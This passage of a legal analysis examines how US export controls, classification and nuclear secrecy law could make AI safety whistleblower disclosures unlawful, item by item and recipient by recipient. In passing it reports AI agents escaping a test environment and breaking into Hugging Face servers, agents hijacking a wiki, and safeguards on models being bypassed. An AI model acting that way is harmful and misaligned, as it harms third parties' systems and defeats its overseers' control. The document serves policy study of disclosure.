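# When export controls and nuclear secrecy law could make AI safety disclosures unlawful

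## Safety disclosures and the three kinds of law that can forbid them

A safety disclosure is a report about a risk, failure or test result of an AI system, made to someone outside the normal chain of approval. The person who makes it usually works for a company that builds frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The recipient may be a regulator, a reporter, a researcher elsewhere or anyone with an internet connection. The familiar risks are that the employer will dismiss the employee, sue over a confidentiality agreement or withhold shares. A disclosure can also break export or secrecy laws, even if its only purpose is to warn people. The United States restricts exports of certain technical information, punishes some leaks of classified information, and has kept nuclear weapons information under a separate secrecy statute since 1946. China has secrecy and export laws that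 cover staff at its AI companies.

### What insiders know

Employees see an AI system before anyone else, and often in a different version from the one the public gets. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that the versions a company runs internally may be more capable than the public release and may lack its safeguards. Staff are therefore the first to learn that a model failed a test, that managers released it anyway, or that an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) left the environment meant to contain it. In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

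Such knowledge can stay inside a company for a long time. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face announced the breach, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with two people who help AI whistleblowers. Other OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki, and OpenAI reportedly knew about it for months before independent researchers revealed it, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). Around the start of October OpenAI said it had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity".

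That same week OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, citing their handling of sensitive information. They dispute the company's account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

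A company can waive its own policies and confidentiality agreements, and public pressure can persuade it to do so. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024 to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, with nearly $2 million of equity at stake, and how OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story. A company cannot waive export and secrecy laws, because they protect the state's interests. An employer that approved a disclosure, or made one itself, could break the same law as an employee acting alone.

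The OpenAI dispute shows how the two can overlap. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If any of it was detailed enough, and any recipient was a foreign person, sharing it would have raised an export law question separate from company policy. For an individual, "foreign person" means someone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee.

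### Export control, classification and Restricted Data

Export control is the broadest of the three kinds of US law, and several agencies share it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items on the US Munitions List and the technical data about them. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also lists smaller regimes run by the Treasury for sanctions, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for equipment related to reactor vessels, and the Energy Department for technology used to produce special nuclear material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can fuel a bomb. Information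 comes under the EAR or the ITAR because of its content, even if no official has stamped it and nobody has signed anything. The prohibitions in the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, the part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that sets out offences under the EAR, begin with the words "No person may". The Arms Export Control Act, the U.S. Code provision behind the ITAR, likewise punishes "any person" who wilfully violates the rules. The ITAR text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, applies the technical-data controls whether or not the exporter makes defence articles. The main limit on export control is that it concerns foreign countries and foreign persons, so in most cases it does not cover a conversation between two US citizens in Chicago.

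Classification depends on an official's decision, made under rules that the president sets by executive order, currently Executive Order 13526 of 2009. An official may classify information only if it falls into one of the order's categories, if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and if the government owns it, controls it, or produced or commissioned it. Officials therefore cannot classify a test that an AI company runs for itself on its own computers, but that can change once the government takes part. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, agencies including the National Security Agency must develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". An employee will ordinarily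 need a security clearance and a signed non-disclosure agreement with the government to receive a classified assessment of their own company's model. Executive Order 13526's rules on access do not cover someone who never signed such an agreement, but criminal law may still apply to them. No single statute punishes every leak. Prosecutors mostly use the Espionage Act of 1917, which covers information relating to the national defence and applies to people with or without clearances. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* discusses how such prosecutions can conflict with freedom of speech and of the press.

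Restricted Data, which the Energy Department administers, covers a narrower subject. The department's *Restricted Data* uses the definition in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which includes all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. The atomic energy acts are the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting the dissemination of information, according to the history *Security Classification of Information*. Other information becomes classified only when an official classifies it, but on the reading that lawyers call "born secret", Restricted Data is restricted from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The government relied on that reading in 1979 when it sued to stop *The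 Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The offence in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* covers "whoever, lawfully or unlawfully," has the information and communicates it to "any individual or person", so it can apply to someone who has no clearance and has signed nothing, even if the recipient is not foreign. The person must, however, intend to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage, or have reason to believe that someone will use the data in that way.

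Lawmakers were worried about the reach of secrecy law into private work by 1980, when the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* covered inventions that the government orders kept secret, public cryptography and Restricted Data. Cryptography is perhaps the closest of these to AI, because mathematicians in universities and companies were producing results that the government considered militarily sensitive.

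### Four items and five recipients

Suppose that an employee of a US AI company believes the public is at risk, and holds four things:

- (a) a statement that managers released a model after it failed a safety test;
- (b) the test scores and method;
- (c) transcripts in which the model gives technical detail about a controlled item;
- (d) the model's weights.

Each item helps to prove the one before it. The statement in (a) is an accusation, and the scores and method in (b) show what it is based on. The transcripts in (c) show what failing the test meant in practice, and with the weights in (d) an outside expert could repeat the whole test. An employee who wants to be believed therefore has a reason to disclose the later items, which governments have most reason to restrict.

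Transcripts of type (c) are fairly easy to obtain. In tests described in Just Security, the Law Reform Institute worked with an ITAR expert and asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, without trying to bypass their safeguards. Every model produced information that would likely count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of the Munitions List. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the results show what kind of text the models produce but provide little evidence about whether the designs would work. The testers also withheld the categories to avoid giving anyone a guide. An institute can publish a finding without such details, but an employee accusing their own managers may find it harder to persuade anyone without them.

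Item (d) needs more explanation. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, often hundreds of billions of them in a large model. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, runs them through a long series of calculations with the weights, and predicts the next word or piece of a word. It adds that piece to the text and repeats the process. The software for this is fairly standard, and most of what the company paid for in training is in the weights, which are files that someone can copy. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. Just Security points out that they can also modify it for malicious purposes or study it to develop a competing system. The company can switch off an outsider's account, but it can't switch off a copy of the weights on someone else's machines.

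The employee could disclose to five kinds of recipient. One is a US regulator or member of Congress, who is part of the government whose interests these laws protect. The Arms Export Control Act states that its enforcement subsection does not authorise withholding information from Congress, but that provision limits the executive branch and does not protect employees. Another is a journalist who is a US citizen. Telling the journalist may not involve a foreign person, but publication could then make the information available to foreign persons.

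The third recipient is a foreign colleague in the same office, who may work on the same model every day. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Deemed Exports*). In June 2026, BIS ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

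A foreign regulator may be responsible for the safety of the same model in its own market. The EAR state that complying with them does not relieve anyone of duties under foreign law, so a company could be required to give a foreign regulator information that US law restricts. The last recipient is the public internet, where a post reaches friendly and hostile governments at the same time.

### The questions that decide each case

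The four items and five recipients make twenty possible disclosures, and the law can treat each differently. The first question is whether the information is controlled at all. Information is subject to the EAR only if it meets the regulations' definition of "technology". Even then it may not need a licence, because other parts of the rules set that requirement. Whether information is classified depends on whether an official decided to classify it, but information may be Restricted Data because of its subject matter alone. One transcript can fall under several regimes at once, and BIS warns exporters that they may have to comply with more than one programme.

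If the information is controlled, the next question is whether disclosing it counts as an export or a forbidden communication. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Coverage of more than exports* includes, among the things "you might not regard as an 'export'", an oral briefing to a foreign national in the United States and the electronic transmission of non-public data to someone abroad. An informal conversation can therefore qualify, even if no document changes hands. Under the Restricted Data statute, the recipient's nationality does not decide whether a communication is forbidden.

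The EAR do not cover information that is already published or that arises from fundamental research, which is broadly research whose results scientists ordinarily share. These exclusions could matter a great deal because much AI safety work appears in public papers. They also raise the question of whether an employee who posts controlled information on the public internet thereby makes it "published", or whether the law requires permission first.

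Whistleblower laws may not protect an employee who makes such a disclosure. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, they complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said that existing law generally protects California employees from dismissal when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not when they go to private third parties or the press. Protection from dismissal is separate from protection against prosecution, and an employee who takes item (c) to a regulator may need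 both.

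## Which AI safety findings count as controlled technology

Export law controls information because of what it helps someone build or use. Under the EAR, as published by BIS, information counts as "technology" if it is necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for its operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing. An item can be a physical product, software or other technology. The information can take any form, including a spoken remark or a blueprint. The definition lists "models" among the possible forms, but that wording dates back to at least 1996 and is unrelated to today's AI models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

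The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in a note to the regulations that information outside the definition is not subject to the EAR, apart from some rules on foreign boycotts. If information meets the definition, and no exclusion for published information or open research applies, the next step is to look for a matching entry on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of restricted products, software and technology. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, such as 9A610 for certain military aircraft and 9E610 for the related technology. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list gets the label EAR99. Most EAR99 technology can be exported without a licence, though exports to some destinations and customers need one.

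The State Department's rules also start from a list, the US Munitions List, whose items are called defence articles. The eCFR's *Technical data* defines the term mainly as information required to design, develop, produce, manufacture, assemble, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a defence article. The term also covers classified information about defence articles, information under an invention secrecy order, and software directly related to defence articles. It excludes scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, basic marketing information and general descriptions of a system. "Test" here refers to testing a defence article such as a missile, so a company's test of its own chatbot is not covered unless something in the test concerns an item on the Munitions List.

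Whether AI findings are controlled depends largely on whether a model is itself a listed item. If it were, information required to build it could become controlled technology too. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of some models on the control list, but the government never enforced that rule, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026. The list now appears to have no entry for general-purpose AI models as such. The June 2026 order against Anthropic complicates this, because it treated two models as items that need a licence. If those models are "technology", they should be necessary for some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the order does not name one.

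A model built for a weapon is a different case because it is a defence article or part of one, so a finding about it could be technical data. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, describes how developers can integrate a trained model into software and deploy it in military equipment.

### What "required" leaves out

Much of the knowledge behind an item on the control list is not itself controlled. The General Technology Note, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *General Technology and Software Notes*, restricts only technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. "Required" technology is the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the performance, characteristics or functions that put the item on the list.

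BIS illustrates "required" with a product that is on the list only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer can reach 399 MHz with methods A, B and C, and 400 or more by adding methods D and E. Only D and E are "required" technology, although the factory may need all five methods to make the product. Information counts as technology only if it is "necessary" for some item, and it falls under a listed item's controls only if it is "required" for that item.

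The word "required" narrows the rules less when an entry sets no performance threshold. In the entry for military aircraft, for example, the controlling characteristic is that the aircraft is designed for military use. BIS states that any technology peculiar to making such an aircraft therefore counts as required, "regardless of significance". By the same reasoning, if an entry names a toxin, a minor trick useful only for making that toxin could count. A minor trick for making computer chips would more likely fall outside the controls, because it would have to be responsible for getting the chip past a threshold.

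The word "use" also narrows the controls somewhat, because BIS defines it as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. On a plain reading, an explanation of how to operate a machine is not "use" technology by itself, unless the entry for that machine lists operation separately. The ITAR definition joins its activities with "or", so information on any one of them is enough.

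### Findings about the model

A report of negligence is the easiest case to classify. Suppose an employee writes that managers released a model despite a failed test for biological weapons risk and two warnings from the test team. Nobody can use that information to build or operate anything, so it is not technology under the EAR or technical data under the ITAR, and there is no need to check the control lists. The same is true of names, dates, arguments about deadlines and the fact that someone switched off a safeguard, as long as the emails that prove it contain no technical material.

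Evaluation scores are nearly as safe. An outsider who reads that a model answered 70% of a set of virology questions correctly can infer that the model has the knowledge, but doesn't acquire it. The method behind the score needs more care. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how AI companies run these tests. Evaluators ask the model short questions about biological weapons and hold extended conversations with it about designing them. They also set multi-step tasks in which the model designs a pathogen's genetic sequence and drafts a matching laboratory protocol. In other tests, the model engineers harmless organisms as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

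A description this general reveals nothing sensitive, but the full set of questions with model answers might, and so might the prompts. Bloomfield and colleagues think the EAR could apply, for example, to the work of a Canadian researcher at an AI company who designs prompts to draw out instructions for making ricin, a poison. Results from the harmless organisms should be easier to share, since those organisms are presumably not on the list.

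Training methods and model architecture (the layout of the network) probably meet the definition of technology if they are detailed enough for another company to work from, because they are information for developing software. As long as models have no entry on the control list, though, this information would ordinarily be EAR99. The EAR also exclude system descriptions, but only non-proprietary ones, and a frontier company usually treats its architecture as a trade secret. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, are on the control list, and technology required for the use of a listed item can be on it too. An employee who describes in detail how the company's data centres work may therefore be at greater legal risk than one who describes a model's architecture.

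BIS could change the status of training methods quickly. The control list has a holding category, the 0Y521 series, for items that BIS wants to restrict before it settles on a permanent classification. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use it to publish technical thresholds for AI models. If BIS did, an employee could need a licence to describe a training method to a foreign researcher, even if the method had been EAR99 a few days earlier.

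Interpretability research examines what happens inside a model, such as which internal signals appear when it produces a false statement. Such a finding describes the model and would be at most EAR99 technology for developing models. A possible exception is a working procedure for a listed toxin that researchers decode from the model's internals, which would presumably have the same status as if the model had printed it.

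Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model past its safeguards, so it is information about operating the model, and again the model has no entry on the control list. The doubt concerns models that are good at hacking, because Category 4 of the list, which deals with computers, covers some tools for breaking into other people's systems. For that category, the EAR separately define "vulnerability disclosure" as reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Reporting a jailbreak to the AI company fits that definition well, but reporting it to a journalist does not, since journalists are not responsible for repairs. It also isn't clear that a jailbreak is a "vulnerability" in this sense. Officials do take jailbreaks seriously. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites,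 the June 2026 order followed a US company's warning that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's models and gained access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. However, the order restricted the models and did not mention any licence for describing the bypass.

Technology classified as EAR99 can still need a licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that BIS can inform a person, orally or in writing, that a transfer needs a licence because of who might receive the item or how they might use it, even if the technology would otherwise need none. Other rules restrict what US persons may do to support weapons programmes anywhere in the world. These rules prohibit any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the design of biological weapons, so Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether an American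 on a safety team could break them by getting a model to describe steps towards a modified pathogen. They argue that good-faith testing should not count as a violation, but they want BIS to confirm this because researchers may otherwise fear prison.

### Transcripts with hazardous content

A safety finding is most likely to be controlled technology when it contains the model's own answers. In biology, the EAR restrict proprietary information on how to produce listed pathogens and toxins, and Bloomfield and colleagues name Nipah virus, the 1918 strain of pandemic influenza and ricin. The ITAR apply if someone has specifically designed or modified the agent for military purposes. The Commerce Department might therefore have jurisdiction over a transcript on producing ricin, and the State Department over one on turning anthrax spores into a weapon.

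For many biological technologies, the EAR require no licence if the recipient is from one of the 43 members of the Australia Group, a set of mostly Western governments that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR, by contrast, require authorisation for almost any foreign recipient, and their exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia don't cover controlled information on biological agents. An employee who wants to show a transcript to a British expert would therefore have to know which rules apply to it, which may depend on a few sentences in the transcript.

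Chemistry raises similar questions. For conventional weapons, Just Security gives the hypothetical examples of code for a missile guidance system and schematics for an advanced radar component. Either could be technical data if it were specific enough. An explanation of how radar works would not be, because universities teach that principle. Answers about chips depend more on thresholds. Textbooks give a general account of how factories print circuits on silicon, but a process recipe that takes a factory into the listed range could be required technology. For cyberattacks, the model's answer may be a working program, which the EAR treat as software, so its status depends on whether it matches a software entry on the list. A transcript about nuclear weapon design may also be Restricted Data under a separate statute.

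Transcripts often mix controlled and uncontrolled material, such as one controlled paragraph in ten pages of ordinary chemistry. In principle an employee could remove that paragraph and share the rest, because the EAR control only the portion that is "required". But Just Security estimates that classifying information under either set of rules typically takes an expert hours, and the answer also depends on the recipient's nationality and location. A safety team may have thousands of transcripts. An employee who is about to resign would struggle to sort them without the company's export lawyers, and asking those lawyers for help would reveal the plan to share them.

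### What the Law Reform Institute found

The main public evidence that models produce controlled information comes from the Law Reform Institute's tests, in which every model gave what was probably technical data in at least one of several categories. The Institute's ITAR expert had prepared "commodity jurisdiction" analyses for the State Department, which help decide whether an item belongs on the Munitions List. The testers called the result a proof of concept and acknowledged that it was not a comprehensive benchmark.

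"At least one" is a modest result, because it would be true of a model that succeeded in one category and failed in all the others. Just Security does not report success rates. The expert judged that an answer would "likely" qualify, but the State Department did not rule on any of the answers. On the other hand, the testers used no jailbreaks, and Just Security cites research in which professional red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, got past safety defences more than 70% of the time. A company's own red team would probably collect more serious material than the Institute did, and those are the transcripts an employee would have.

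Because nobody built the items, the tests also leave open whether the designs work, which could affect whether they are controlled. If a design does not work, it is hard to see how it could be "peculiarly responsible" for a missile's performance, or "required" to produce one, so a confident but wrong answer might not be controlled. A partly correct answer still might be, since the definitions do not require information to be complete. Arguing that the answer was wrong would also be awkward for a whistleblower, who would be telling the public that the model gives dangerous help while telling a court that the help was useless, and who could not realistically build the weapon to settle the point.

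### Does it matter that a machine wrote it?

The Institute argues that it makes no legal difference whether a model generated the information, because neither the ITAR nor the EAR definition mentions an author. The ITAR cover information required for a defence article, and the EAR cover information necessary for an item, whether an engineer wrote it, someone copied it from a blueprint or a model generated it. Just Security adds the practical point that a detailed schematic of a guidance system is equally dangerous in a leaked file and in a chat window. The Institute's argument is strong on the text of the regulations, and it would be odd if having a model rewrite a controlled document freed it from the rules.

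The best argument against treating a model's answers as controlled technology is that models learn largely from public text, so much of what they produce may already be public. Just Security accepts that many answers will qualify for the exclusions for public information, but argues that a model can also combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains. Giving an answer to one user also doesn't count as publishing it, even if the model is open to everyone. An employee could therefore need a licence to pass on a transcript, even though any customer might be able to get the same answer by asking the same question.

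When a foreign customer's prompt produces controlled information, it is debatable who the exporter is. Just Security identifies the exporter as the company that developed and deployed the model, at least when that company keeps the weights private. The question is simpler for a whistleblower. When an engineer emails technical drawings abroad, the exporter is the engineer or the engineer's employer. An employee who emails a transcript abroad is in much the same position, however the law treats the original chat.

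Much of this argument comes from one small group. Khawam and Schnabel, who wrote the biosecurity article with a third co-author, hold senior posts at the Law Reform Institute, which also ran the tests. Their reading has some outside support. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), asked the White House science office to remove "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". He wanted BIS and the State Department either to give general authorisations for exports connected with safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or to confirm that companies did not need them. The request suggests that OpenAI's lawyers were unsure whether the rules applied.

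### Guidance since December 2025

Bloomfield and colleagues called in December 2025 for both agencies to explain how the rules apply to biosecurity tests. A year later, neither agency appears to have done so, or to have issued guidance on model outputs in general. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes guidance that BIS issued at the end of May, but that guidance covered exports of computing hardware to companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries. BIS's *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions* includes a 2026 entry on advanced computing and a 2021 entry on cybersecurity items. The November 2026 rule that rescinded the controls on weights otherwise concerns chips and the data centres that use them.

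The June 2026 order is the closest thing to an official statement on outputs. Lawyers can read it broadly, to mean that BIS now regards AI models as controlled technology. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was mainly concerned with the offensive material these particular models could produce. That reading would bring BIS closer to the Institute's position that the content of an answer is what counts, but the order went to a single company and included no guidance on how to classify a transcript.

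BIS classifies items on request, but under its regulations nobody may rely on such a classification, or on an advisory opinion, as a determination that the item is subject to the EAR. An employee who submitted a transcript could therefore learn which list entry it matches without getting a ruling on whether the EAR apply to it.

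## When telling someone counts as an export

Suppose the transcript in item (c) contains controlled technology that requires an export licence. Whether the employee breaks the EAR then depends on what they do with the transcript and who receives it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as, among other things, an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". The definition also includes deemed exports of source code and technology.

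Congress put the deemed export into the Export Control Reform Act, whose definitions, at the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*, expressly include a release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. This is stronger support than Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, suggests when it says that Congress ratified the rule by acquiescence. An employee would therefore struggle to argue that BIS had no power to make the rule.

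### Sending and carrying

Sending or carrying technology out of the United States is an export, no matter who receives it. Emailing it from San Francisco to an American reporter in Berlin counts, and so does carrying a transcript that contains it on a flight to Toronto, even if nobody reads the transcript there.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, moving unclassified technology abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption protects it to a US government standard or an equally effective one, and the owner does not intentionally store it in certain countries, including China. The sender and the recipient may be the same person, so an employee can take the file to Toronto on a properly encrypted laptop.

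Encryption does not help much if the recipient is foreign. The exception covers sending the file, but when a foreign recipient decrypts and reads the transcript, the sender has caused a release, which needs the same permission as an export. The ITAR have a similar exception in the eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, which explicitly requires the intended recipient to be the sender, a US person in the United States or someone authorised to receive the data.

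### Release

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology is released when a foreign person inspects something that "reveals" it or learns it through "oral or written exchanges". Even an explanation from memory counts. *Deemed Export*, a staff page from SLAC, a US national laboratory in California, also lists hands-on training with controlled equipment.

The word "reveals" excludes some cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because the person has not yet learned anything. If an employee puts the transcript in a shared folder, the release happens when a foreign colleague opens it. The Harvard Law Review essay uses the same distinction to argue that a hosted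 model is not released to customers who merely use it. The Anthropic order had raised that question.

Suppose the employee leaves an encrypted archive with a friend in Paris as insurance against losing the evidence. The friend cannot read it without the password, and sending the password later would need the same authorisation as sending the files if the employee knows that it will lead to an unlicensed release. BIS also holds responsible anyone who uses a password to transfer controlled technology without a required licence, even if that person did not know the technology was controlled. This rule covers releases "to yourself", so an employee who is a foreign person could break it by logging into a restricted folder to look for evidence.

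For software, the deemed-export rule covers source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read, "but not object code", the version that a computer runs. This is presumably because a reader can learn how a program works from its source code but can learn very little from object code without a lot of effort. If a model has written a controlled hacking tool, giving the source code to a foreign colleague in the same office is a deemed export, but giving them the runnable version is not. Emailing either version to London is an export. Models usually write source code, so the exclusion for object code would probably not cover most transcripts.

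The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to model weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the architecture together make up the entire working model. Weights are at least as hard to read as object code, but it would be risky for an employee to rely on that to justify giving them to a foreign colleague.

### Who is foreign, and from where

Whether an individual is a foreign person depends on their legal status, not on how long they have lived in the country. An engineer who received a green card last month is not a foreign person, but a colleague who has worked in California on a temporary visa for ten years is, unless they also have protected status, for example as a refugee. The ITAR definition, *§ 120.63 Foreign person* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations, also covers foreign governments, as well as companies and other groups that are not incorporated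 in the United States.

The next step is to assign the person to a country. BIS uses the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the State Department's ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

A researcher working in Seattle on a visa might have been born in China and later become a Canadian citizen. If the employee tells this researcher about a controlled manufacturing process, the conversation counts under the EAR as an export to Canada, which may not need a licence. If they discuss a missile component controlled under the ITAR, the conversation counts as an export to both Canada and China.

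Whether a disclosure is legal can depend on the recipient's nationality and location. Just Security describes a transfer that may need no licence if it goes to a Canadian in Canada, may trigger the deemed-export rules if it goes to a South African in the United States, and may be illegal if it goes to a Russian in Russia. Few people know their colleagues' full immigration history, and asking for it before raising a safety concern would be odd. Even companies find the test difficult. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, four commenters raised problems with deemed exports, especially how to work out who counts as a permanent resident of a foreign country. BIS agreed that the comments had merit but postponed the issue.

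### When the employee does the telling

Under the EAR definition that Just Security quotes, the exporter is whoever controls the sending from inside the United States with the "authority of the principal party in interest". A whistleblower who sends a transcript without their company's knowledge lacks that authority, and so could argue that they are not an exporter.

The argument probably would not help. Under *Part 764* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), "no person" may take an action that the regulations prohibit, and the release rule covers "any act" that causes a release. BIS's 2016 explanation of hacking supports this reading. If someone breaks into a company's database and takes controlled technology, the hacker has caused the release, not the company that stored the data. By analogy, an employee who copies a transcript against the company's wishes is responsible for the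 release when a foreign person reads it.

A manager who agrees to the disclosure may also be liable, because Part 764 forbids anyone to "permit, or approve" a prohibited act. The company's consent might protect the employee from dismissal, but it would not replace a licence.

### US officials

Giving the transcript to a US official in Washington is the safest choice under export law. Passing technology between two people in the United States is not an export if neither is a foreign person, and the ITAR have an equivalent rule. The ITAR definition of a US person includes federal, state and local government bodies, so a state attorney general's office counts. The employee needs no licence or licence exception, although classified information and Restricted Data have separate rules. BIS also invites anyone who learns of an export violation to report it to its Office of Export Enforcement, which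 could suit an employee reporting that the model has been giving controlled technology to customers abroad.

An exception is needed when the official is overseas, for example at an embassy. The eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out Licence Exception GOV, which allows exports to a US agency "solely for its official use". The exception does not apply if the agency merely passes the item on for someone outside the US government, so the employee could not use it to send the item to a foreign regulator through the embassy.

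GOV also has a gap for restrictions based on the end user or end use. Under *Part 736* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), licence exceptions generally override only three of the EAR's ten general prohibitions, which do not include those restrictions. BIS based its June 2026 letter to Anthropic on the end-use rules. If a similar letter covered the technology in a transcript, GOV would probably not authorise sending the transcript to an embassy.

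### US journalists

Like handing the transcript to the official, handing it to a journalist who is a US citizen and works in New York is not an export. But suppose the journalist tells the employee that she will send it to a chemist in Paris to check whether the instructions would work, and she does not have the licence this requires. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to transfer an item that is going to be exported if they know that a violation is about to occur or that someone intends one. The employee could therefore break the law by handing over the transcript in New York, before the journalist has sent it anywhere. No licence exception applies to this prohibition.

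The employee is safer if they had no reason to expect the email to Paris. BIS generally does not treat a first transfer as causing a later one by somebody else, unless the first person conspired in it or knew it would happen. An employee who never discussed the reporter's plans could still be liable, because the EAR defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that the later transfer will happen. An employee could reduce the risk by telling the reporter which pages may be controlled and asking her to keep them in the United States and away from foreign staff.

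Most sources expect a reporter to publish. The EAR's exclusion for published information determines whether publication would be lawful, and therefore whether that expectation creates a problem.

### Foreign colleagues

Whether sharing material with a foreign colleague in the same office requires a licence depends on the technology and the colleague's country. The definition of a deemed export does not depend on the employee's reasons, so the rules treat asking a colleague to check a worrying transcript the same as selling it to them. The colleague may already have access to the material. If the company obtained a licence for that access, a conversation within the licence's terms should be fine. If the company needed a licence and never applied, it may have been breaking the rules for months, and the employee could report that too.

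If the employee tells an Indian colleague in the company's London office, the EAR can treat the release as a "deemed reexport" from Britain to India. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* exempts some releases to a foreign office's regular staff if the office itself is authorised to have the technology.

### Foreign regulators and AI safety institutes

A foreign regulator is a foreign person even if its staff meet the employee in Washington. Licence Exception GOV may help too, because it covers many items sent to agencies of "cooperating governments" for official use within their territory. The cooperating governments are Singapore, Taiwan and those in the EAR's Country Group A:1, which includes the United Kingdom. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of a British government department and so appears to qualify. The exception isn't reserved for companies,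 so an individual could presumably use it, but a private message to a friend at the institute would be hard to describe as official use.

The exception excludes some of the material that a safety institute would most want to see. It does not cover technology the United States controls to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, or "cybersecurity items", a category that could include a hacking tool written by a model. It also does not authorize sending ITAR technical data.

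European Union bodies may not qualify. An intergovernmental body qualifies only if all its members are cooperating governments, and the regulation names the European Aviation Safety Agency as one that does not. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, could be excluded for the same reason. An employee might therefore be able to send a document to a national agency in Paris without a licence but need one to send it to the AI Office in Brussels.

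### A public website

For encryption software, the EAR treat making a program available online to people abroad as an export, unless the person who posts it takes adequate precautions. They have no equivalent provision for other technology. On BIS's view of potential access, a post that nobody has opened would not yet be a release, but this would protect the employee only briefly. Once a foreign reader opens the page, the post has caused a release, and a download abroad also looks like a transmission out of the country. The employee's main defence would be the exclusion for published information.

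### Technology control plans

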